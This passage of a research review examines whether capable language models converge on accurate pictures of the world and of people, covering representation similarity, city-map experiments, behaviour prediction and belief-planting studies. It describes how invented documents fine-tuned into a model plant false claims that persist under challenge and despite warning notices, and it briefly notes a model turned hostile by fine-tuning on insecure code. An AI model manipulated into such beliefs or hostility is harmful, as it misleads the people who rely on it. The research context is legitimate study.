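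Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The models group items into the same broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words.

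Newer language models also fit the original trend poorly. Koepke and colleagues ranked 55 models by their scores on science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. The recent models were more capable than the best models in the original trend, but no more similar to the vision model. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked models by how well they predict text or everyday scenes, so part of the disagreement depends on what capability means.

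These results weaken the claim that all kinds of data lead to the same representation, but they are less of a problem for the narrower claim that language models converge with one another. In larger collections, models trained on the same kind of data still shared many neighbours (overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62). Six language models from different families also agreed closely on the similarity between captions in the same category (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98).

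### Agreement between language models

Language models would agree this closely if they had all worked out the same facts about the world, or if they had all learned from much the same web pages. Huh and colleagues note that the agreement could also arise because developers share preferences and hardware, and often aim for systems that reason like people. The agreement would support the correction hypothesis only if it appeared between models whose training text has little in common. Huh and colleagues cite one suggestive case, in which researchers connected the first half of a model trained in English to the second half of one trained in French, and the combination worked. But Waight and colleagues found that one model can describe China's government differently in two languages, so similar representations across languages don't guarantee similar descriptions.

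Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It also compared untrained versions, whose parameters were still random. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and a neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435. Two problems with similar wording produce similar activity even in a random network, so models can represent the problems similarly without having learned anything. Shuffling the items would not correct for this, because the similarity is real but comes from the input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a model's representations depend on the data it is processing as well as on the model, so capability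 alone is unlikely to explain why they align.

Usama and Chang also found that the models had more similar activity on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had more similar activity than pairs that gave the same answer.

The similarity between models also depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models read a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

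The figures may not support so strong a conclusion. Usama and Chang did not calibrate CKA, and each group of hard or easy problems had only about 200 items, so chance similarity was probably high. They measured activity at the last word of the problem, where the final layers prepare the first word of the answer. Models may differ there only because one tends to begin with "The" and another with "Let's". But the study shows that two models can encode a question about people similarly and still answer it differently.

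### Seven tasks about 5,075 cities

Nobody can vary the world, the training text and the tasks separately with commercial models, but Park (2026) did so on a small scale in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. The world consisted of the map positions of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. Park used these positions to calculate the answers to seven kinds of question, then trained small language models to predict the questions and answers as text, without showing them the positions. A typical line of training text gave the names of two cities and the distance between them.

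| Task | What the model had to work out | Arrangement of cities in a model trained on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | A sheet |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
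| Perimeter | The length of the outline around several cities | Often a sheet |
| Crossing | Whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross | None, because the model failed to learn the task |

A linear probe could recover the cities' positions from every model that had learned its task, even though the models' internal arrangements of the cities looked very different. For some pairs of tasks, the similarity between the models' representations, measured by CKA, was as low as 0.48. Two models can therefore contain the same facts about the world and still score low on similarity.

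Park then trained models on two tasks each. Every pair of models scored above 0.84, even those with no task in common. With three tasks each, the average for models with no shared task levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. No model could learn the crossing task when trained on it alone, but models could learn it alongside any other task. When Park trained a model on all seven tasks, a simple plot of its internal activity looked like a map of the world.

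This is good evidence for the argument that training on many tasks leaves fewer possible representations. The models trained on one task were also accurate at that task, so better performance doesn't explain why models trained on several tasks were more alike. Size should also have inflated the measured similarity only slightly, since the models were equally large and Park compared about 4,500 cities using only 256 numbers for each. However, all the models had the same design, so the experiment tests only one of the reasons for convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed.

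Park's experiment also gave the models only correct answers, an advantage that models learning about people don't have. If Park had calculated all seven kinds of answer from a map that put Africa too far north, the models would presumably have converged just as well on the wrong map. Training on varied tasks removes what is peculiar to each task but keeps what the tasks have in common. In the same way, a model trained on many news outlets that all overreport homicide would keep that distortion.

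### A hundred invented cities

Park next tested whether a trained model could add new cities to its map. He invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions involving them. He mixed in some of the original training data so the model would not forget the other cities.

A model fine-tuned on angle questions about the new cities in Atlantis could answer all kinds of questions about them reasonably well, but a model fine-tuned on distance questions could use the cities only in distance questions. Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance often did worse.

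To find where the model had placed the new cities, he trained a probe on the positions of 4,000 old ones and applied it to those in Atlantis. When the fine-tuning included the distance task, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large as with other tasks. The model had apparently stored the new cities separately from its map. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed the new cities as accurately as the old ones, so the unusual location did not cause the errors. A wider model, with about four times as many parameters, had the same problem with distance.

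Distance was also the task whose single-task model differed most from the others. Park doesn't claim that this difference causes the failure, and the models are tiny compared with commercial ones. If something similar happens in larger models, fine-tuning a model on facts about a little-known community might improve its answers to one kind of question without changing how it otherwise describes that community. The same facts might affect more of its descriptions if they were in the pretraining text.

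### Agreement far from the training data

Scientific models allow a better test of whether agreement implies accuracy, because researchers can check their predictions against physical calculations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to the best model's. Weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

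Nearly all the materials models performed poorly on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations were similar because they had all lost the details that distinguish one large molecule from another. The models converged on an accurate representation only for molecules close to their training data.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training dataset were more alike than two with the same design but different datasets. They conclude that current materials models still depend on their limited data and don't yet encode anything universal.

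By analogy, language models might agree about American office workers because their training data includes a lot of text about them. They might also agree about herders in a region with few written records because they all use the same generic description. Neighbour overlap might be high in both cases, so agreement between models is least reliable as evidence about people who rarely appear in text.

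### How often text must repeat a fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how the amount of text about something affects the way a model encodes it. They studied factual relations such as a country and its largest city, or a musician and an instrument. If a model encodes a relation linearly, a single formula approximately converts its activity for the subject into its activity for the answer:

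activity for the answer ≈ W × (activity for the subject) + b

The same W and b have to work for every pair in the relation. To test this, the researchers used the formula to alter the model's activity for "Miles Davis", for example, and checked whether the model then predicted that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such changes worked.

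They also counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the pretraining text. Relations became almost perfectly linear once the average pair had appeared together often enough, whether this happened early or late in pretraining.

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

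The larger models needed fewer repetitions, as the correction hypothesis predicts. But three models are too few to establish a trend, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-J also had different training data.

A model can recall a fact without encoding it linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The test for linearity succeeded for 44% of these pairs, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt. A linear probe could therefore miss facts that a model can recall about a rarely mentioned group of people.

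The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that linearity can help estimate frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate how often a name appears in a model's pretraining text, partly from how linearly the model encodes facts about it. The program estimated 59 occurrences for the name of Will Smith's mother, compared with the true number of 48. It also transferred from one model to another. For GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 42% when it used only the model's confidence and accuracy. A trained model therefore carries a measurable trace of how often its sources mentioned something, regardless of how important that thing is in the world.

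Merullo and colleagues left out social associations, such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Their counts also measure repetition, not truth, so a model could presumably come to represent a false claim linearly too if it appeared thousands of times.

### What similar representations leave open about people

These studies covered pictures and captions, exam questions, cities, molecules and facts about named things. None measured whether models converge in how they represent human motives or conduct, so the results apply only indirectly to a model's picture of humanity.

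Even if two models agreed perfectly about how similar words are to each other, they could still represent the world differently. One model might place "friend", "neighbour", "stranger" and "burglar" along a line in that order, while another places them in reverse. The distances between the words would be the same in both models, so every measure of similarity would give a perfect score without showing which end of the line each model treats as dangerous. It would help to add words such as "kind" and "dangerous" to the comparison and see which is closer to "stranger". Talkie and its modern twin, which learned from different text, would be good models to compare in this way.

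But closeness to "dangerous" would still be ambiguous. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that models represent reality, since the models may all have picked up the same spurious correlation. Models could converge on a representation of strangers as they are, or as people write about them.

These measures reveal even less about a model's attitudes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile to people, but presumably did little to change which words it treats as similar to "human".

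## Do more capable models predict people more accurately?

We can test whether a model's picture of people is accurate by comparing it with real behaviour, but not by comparing it with other models. If a participant in an experiment turned down an offer, a good model of people should have given that refusal a high probability, however newspapers or novels portray such people. Experiments are therefore the most direct test of the correction hypothesis.

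A common measure is the pretraining loss, applied only to what the participant did. The loss is low if the model gave that response a high probability, and very high if the model confidently predicted something else. If the participant refused, a model that gave refusal a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, using natural logarithms, and one that gave it 20% has a loss of 1.61.

### Twenty-six million responses

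*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript records the instructions and everything one participant saw and did in a session. In some experiments, people choose between gambles, divide money or judge moral dilemmas. In another, they press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant pressed R for "seaplane", and a good model of people has to allow for such mistakes.

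The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it gave to the person's actual response. Within the Qwen family, base models predicted people better with each generation. The best model was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. That figure is hard to judge on its own because some experiments offer two options and others ask for any word that comes to mind.

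The improvement supports the correction hypothesis about what a model can infer, but it doesn't show that the model's default picture of people has improved. A transcript shows clearly that the next token comes from a participant in an experiment. It provides the same kind of context as the survey records in the invented example about strangers, which didn't change the strong model's answers in the news. Newer models' training data may also include more psychology papers, including some about these experiments. And many of the tasks test memory, learning or word recognition, which have little to do with how kind or honest people are.

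### The cost of post-training

Binz and colleagues also compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every case. To express the size of the gap, they used Cohen's d:

d = (average loss of post-trained model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

The average d across experiments was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

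These effects are small, since by a common convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the losses of both models followed bell curves of equal width and we drew one loss at random from each, the base model's loss would be lower 50.6% of the time with a d of 0.02 and 54.5% of the time with a d of 0.16. Base models are improving, and assistants may just be improving more slowly, so the growing gap doesn't mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

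Overconfidence can't fully explain the gap. Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's top choice matched the person's, which doesn't depend on how confident the model was, and post-trained models did worse on this measure too. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason by rough shortcuts, and the researchers suggest that training a model to give correct answers overwrites what it learned about those shortcuts. Post-training had also made Llama 3.1 70B's answers less like people's in the survey of beliefs about the world.

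Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education, barely helped. The predictions changed by a d of between −0.02 and 0.02, even in developmental experiments, where age does affect behaviour. The participant's earlier responses may already have given the model most of the information it could use.

### Centaur

Post-training can also improve prediction if its examples are of human behaviour. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average d of 0.28 on kinds of task absent from its training data. This effect is modest but larger than the average harm from ordinary post-training.

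Centaur did less well in *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which compared 20 models on tasks including economic games and personality questionnaires. *BehaviorBench* scored how well each model predicted individuals and how well its predictions matched the spread of responses across the population. Centaur ranked second for the population and 18th for individuals. Its predictions varied almost as much as real people's responses (93% of the human standard deviation), but it often predicted the wrong behaviour for a given person.

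### Repeated games and single decisions

The gap between base and post-trained models is much larger in some games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. The other games were a price negotiation and ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

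For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the game so far, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won. The researchers left out comparisons in which either model assigned too little probability to the valid choices, or in which both predicted poorly. They also ran similar comparisons on games played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

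| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two classic games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Counting wins ignores their margins, so the differences in correlation are more informative. In bargaining, the base model's median advantage was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the two classic games, it was 0.04 for the smaller models and 0.11 for the larger ones. Post-training therefore reduced predictive accuracy more in larger models, as it did in newer models in Psych-201.

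The number of earlier rounds seems to matter more than the rules. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round on, they won 4 and lost 82.

The results for lotteries appear to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made prediction worse in every domain, including risky choices. However, the two measures differ in that the loss heavily penalises a model for being too confident, while a correlation doesn't. Most Psych-201 transcripts also include the participant's earlier responses, which makes them more like the later rounds of a game than like a single decision.

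### What people approve of and what they do

Shapira and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing how people think one should behave from how people actually behave. Raters reward an assistant for fair, cooperative and sensible answers. But in a long game, people bluff, bear grudges and punish opponents who cheated them. A model trained on the raters' preferences may therefore predict behavior that people approve of, even where they rarely behave that way.

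The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. If training maximises a reward r but penalises the model for straying from its base version, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. In an invented example, a base model predicts that a player whose partner has just cheated will retaliate with a probability of 60% and forgive with a probability of 40%. If r/β is 1 higher for forgiving than for retaliating, the probability of forgiveness rises to 64%. The model now makes the wrong prediction, although it has learned nothing new about cheated players.

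The Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own, is a better guide to behaviour in single decisions. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did (0.41 and 0.28 on average), which helped them predict people's choices in these games.

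But the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other, and hardly any rater would call that fair or cooperative. Post-trained models won the comparison in this kind of game too. "Normative" therefore seems to cover two tendencies, one towards decent behaviour and another towards the textbook solution. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found signs of the tendency towards decent behaviour. In a repeated game where players can pay into a common pot, people typically start by paying in about half their money and then pay less each round. Qwen2.5 models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters kept their contributions steady or raised them, whereas a purely self-interested player would have paid nothing. The charitable motives that assistants attribute to whistleblowers may come from the same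 tendency.

Post-training doesn't seem to damage everything a model has learned about populations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world distributions, and the post-trained version did at least as well as the base version in every model family, although all the models did poorly. This fits Shapira and colleagues' view that post-training changes which behaviour a model predicts but leaves its underlying knowledge largely intact.

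### Assuming that people are rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Their rule for a rational choice was to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results and take the gamble with the higher total. Across 9,831 problems, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with what people chose. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people chose.

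Greater capability had mixed effects. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices than the 8B model's did (0.62 against 0.46), but their correlation with the rational rule increased more (0.80 against 0.57). Reasoning also raised the 70B model's correlation with people from 0.53 to 0.62, but it increased the average squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. With reasoning, the models ranked the problems better, but they gave the same answer to a given problem almost every time and so missed how divided people were.

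People make a similar mistake about each other. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw which sets of sweets someone had chosen and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. The participants reasoned as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same task, and GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the participants'.

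The imprint hypothesis would predict this. People often explain one another's behaviour in text, and their explanations tend to make it look more sensible than it was. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing adds to the problem by removing errors of reasoning from books and articles before models are trained on them. However, all five models were assistants, so post-training could also be responsible.

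### Guessing what others will guess

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), a study from HSE University published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, tested five assistants on a game that is won by predicting how other people reason. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone else works this out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Students in a classic experiment guessed 36.7 on average when the fraction was two-thirds, and 27.1 when it was one-half.

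The models guessed lower than the students in both versions, and the researchers conclude that models expect opponents to be more sophisticated than people are. But a guess below the students' average can be a good one. When the fraction was two-thirds, the winning number was about 24.5. Dividing a model's guess by the fraction gives a rough estimate of the average it expected.

| Model | Guess (two-thirds) | Implied average | Guess (one-half) | Implied average |
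|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.0 | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| *Students' real average* | | *36.7* | | *27.1* |

On this reading, the GPT models were nearly right about the students in one version and underestimated them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly right when the fraction was one-half. Only Gemini and Llama clearly overestimated the students in both versions. Each model was also told that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. If the models took this to mean they should play as a typical student, all their guesses were too low.

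Larger models guessed closer to the equilibrium. When the fraction was two-thirds, Llama models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters guessed 53.0, 34.1 and 17.7 on average. If these guesses were based on predictions of the other players' average, the predicted averages were about 80, 51 and 26. The largest model's was the closest to the students' 36.7, but it was too low. A model may recognise this famous game and recite the solution, but the overall pattern held when the researchers disguised the game as a television contest. All five assistants also guessed lower against opponents who had done well on a reasoning test than against those who had done badly, so they did not treat everyone as equally rational.

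### Do the models of 2026 still do this?

Reasoning models tend to make rational choices themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that frontier reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a perfectly rational agent would, while people are much less consistent, especially about losses. These results don't prove that the models expect other people to be rational, because a model could choose rationally and still predict that others won't.

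*BehaviorBench* tests prediction more directly. Huang and colleagues compared the average and spread of some leading models' predictions with those of real people's responses. Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate averages, but its predictions varied only 53% as much as people's responses, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models predict the average response fairly well but underestimate how much people differ, which is a different error from assuming that everyone is rational.

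In the number-guessing game, no model won more than 17% of its sessions against records of human players, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. A player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time by luck, so how poor these results are depends on group size.

Newer models were not always better. In predicting a player's next move on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 on average, compared with 19.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 22.0, worse than the 18.1 of the much older GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers, so reasoning may again have made predictions less accurate, though the two models differ in many other ways. Progress was steadier on personality questionnaires. When models predicted people's answers on a five-point scale from their other answers, Claude Opus 5 was right 49% of the time, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6 and 37% for the small Qwen3-4B.

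### Larger base models, prompts and persuasion

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of their largest models, so Binz et al. and Shapira et al. could compare base and post-trained versions only of open models, which are much smaller. The base versions of frontier models may predict people far better than any model in these studies. If the trends continue, the gap in accuracy between base and post-trained versions may also be larger, but nobody outside the companies can check either possibility.

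Base models predicted people better than post-trained models did even when the prompt was reworded. Shapira and colleagues tried ten wordings for bargaining and negotiation, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, they won 105 and lost 3. They also kept their advantage without the chat format, winning about five times as often as they lost when both models received plain text. These tests took each model's answer immediately, so a post-trained model might still do better if it first reasoned about how people tend to depart from the ideal.

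*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) tested a prompt of this kind in a two-player game, telling models to reason about their opponent before choosing. All the models earned more as a result, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were reliably worse.

A model can therefore become better at a social task such as persuasion without becoming good at predicting people. An assistant that often changes people's minds presumably has some idea of which arguments they respond to, but it could also succeed by supplying more relevant facts than a human could, or by repeating arguments that have worked before. Neither requires an accurate idea of how often people lie, share or hold a grudge.

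## Can a capable model recognise what its training text got wrong or left out?

If a model predicts that bargainers will be more forgiving than they are, its training text may have described them wrongly. This is hard to check because researchers don't know everything the text got wrong, so they plant errors themselves. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train an existing model on thousands of invented documents written as if a false claim were true, then test how firmly the model holds the claim. To study omissions, they keep a fact or a whole subject out of the training text and test whether the model works it out anyway.

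### Planting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a persuasive prompt (the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim) and mechanistic editing, which directly changes the parameters where a model seems to store a fact.

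A model might merely repeat a planted claim, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, meaning how closely the claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model used the claim in related reasoning, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled that for true statements.

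| Method | Used in related reasoning? | Kept under challenge? | Internally like a true statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not | On an ordinary probe, but not on a stricter one |
| Mechanistic editing | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Invented documents | Usually | Usually, unless the claim was absurd | On an ordinary probe usually, on a stricter one only if very plausible |

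To challenge the model, the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model trained on documents usually kept asserting the claim, and sometimes cited details from the invented documents to support it. More reasoning made little difference. In one answer, a version of Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F.

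Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to plant. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used this false law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. It had apparently learned the false law while retaining the correct one.

For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any direction in its activity that separated false statements from true ones. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. For the claims it did catch, the probe may have detected the tone of the invented documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise, rather than any doubt in the model.

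### Plausibility, size and warning labels

Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false claim in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of belief.

False claims about people should therefore be fairly easy to plant in a model. The false claim that most people would keep a lost wallet, for example, doesn't contradict anything as well established as the law of gravity. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually defended subtle falsehoods when challenged, and in their summary of the work they give the claim that children dream in black and white as an example of one.

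Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuning planted six claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. It also planted them more firmly in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller models in its series. The researchers think larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning, but they are unsure how well the method will work on more capable models.

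This is evidence against the idea that capability alone protects a model from false text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, which mixes true and false accounts of the same thing, because the invented documents all agreed with one another and the model was trained on them last. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on such a narrow subject also leaves readable traces in a model's activity, and Slocum and colleagues found such traces even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. An error scattered through pretraining might have a different effect.

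Slocum and colleagues also opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief only in the absurd claims. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. A model can therefore recognise a false document when asked and still come to believe its claims through training.

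The training task may explain this. A model can predict the rest of such a document equally well by learning that cakes bake at 450°F or by learning that documents with this notice give 450°F, and little else in the fine-tuning text favours the second, more careful lesson. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which other training text did favour careful learning. Researchers trained models on facts that agreed with one source and contradicted another, and the models then absorbed more from the reliable source. Knowing how reliable a source has been helps a model predict other text, which may not be true of a warning label.

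The model also did not come to believe the claim when the training conversations instructed it to pretend the claim was true. Once the researchers removed this instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the claim. They suggest that the training changed only how the model plays a role. This fits the persona account of fine-tuning, and may also describe what happens when a model learns from text it recognises as fiction.

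*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to estimate how strongly two small Llama models represented various statements as true. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before fine-tuning. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims, but stayed about the same after training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations. The post concludes that false facts specifically make a model worse at distinguishing truth from falsehood. But training on mathematics problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may be enough to cause the drop.

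### Working out a fact that no document states

A model might recover a missing fact if other text depends on it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". No statement identified City 50337 as Paris, and none mentioned a known city within 2,000 kilometres of it.

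A few distances are enough to identify the city. Suppose one document puts it about 5,800 kilometres from New York. Both Paris and Lima fit. Another document puts it about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo, which rules out Lima, more than 15,000 kilometres away. The two distances still leave two possible points on the globe, and a third distance is needed to determine which is correct. No single document identifies the city, and the model never sees the documents together.

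After training on about 5,000 statements per place, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, which the fine-tuning data never mentioned. It wrote out no reasoning before answering, so it had probably combined the distances in those statements during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt instead, it essentially failed.

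GPT-3.5 did better here than the tiny models in Park's experiment with invented cities. When those models learned a city from distance questions, they could use it only in other distance questions. GPT-3.5 may have done better because it is larger and already knew geography, but Treutlein and colleagues gave it compass directions as well as distances, which could have helped.

Another of their tasks is closer to learning how often people do something. Each training document recorded a single flip of a biased coin, and the model had to learn the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two options, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

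A model could similarly estimate what share of people return lost wallets from many separate stories, without reading any statistic. Unlike the coin flips, though, the stories aren't a fair sample, because people are more likely to write about a wallet if something surprising happened to it. A model that simply averaged the stories would get the rate wrong.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both attempted. For example, its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. This supports the correction hypothesis, but the two models may differ in design and fine-tuning as well as size, and Treutlein and colleagues call for a more careful comparison within a single model family. They also found the ability unreliable when the hidden fact was complicated. When each training example followed one of two unnamed mathematical rules, the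 models identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance.

### What filtering removes

Models cannot always reconstruct knowledge missing from their training text, so developers can benefit from filtering out dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same collection. Removing documents about a hazardous subject prevented the models from acquiring the targeted knowledge, and the protection was resistant to later tampering.

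*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Fine-tuning can quickly reverse unlearning, but it takes longer to restore knowledge that was filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also trained the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

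These gaps are consistent with the hidden-city results. There, the model had to identify only one familiar place, Paris, and thousands of statements depended on its location. A specialist subject, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, and a filter removes the documents most likely to contain clues to them. Models trained on old books have a similar problem, since text from 1930 contains few clues to the details of life in 1960. A much stronger model might infer more from the same remaining text, but these studies can't show how much more.

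Hiding the worst of human conduct from a model would be harder than hiding a specialist subject. Even without crime reports and accounts of atrocities, the training text would still mention locks, courts, apologies and people who are afraid to go home. A capable model could probably infer from these that people hurt one another, but it would have much less evidence for estimating how often and why they do so, or for recognising the early signs of abuse in a user's message.

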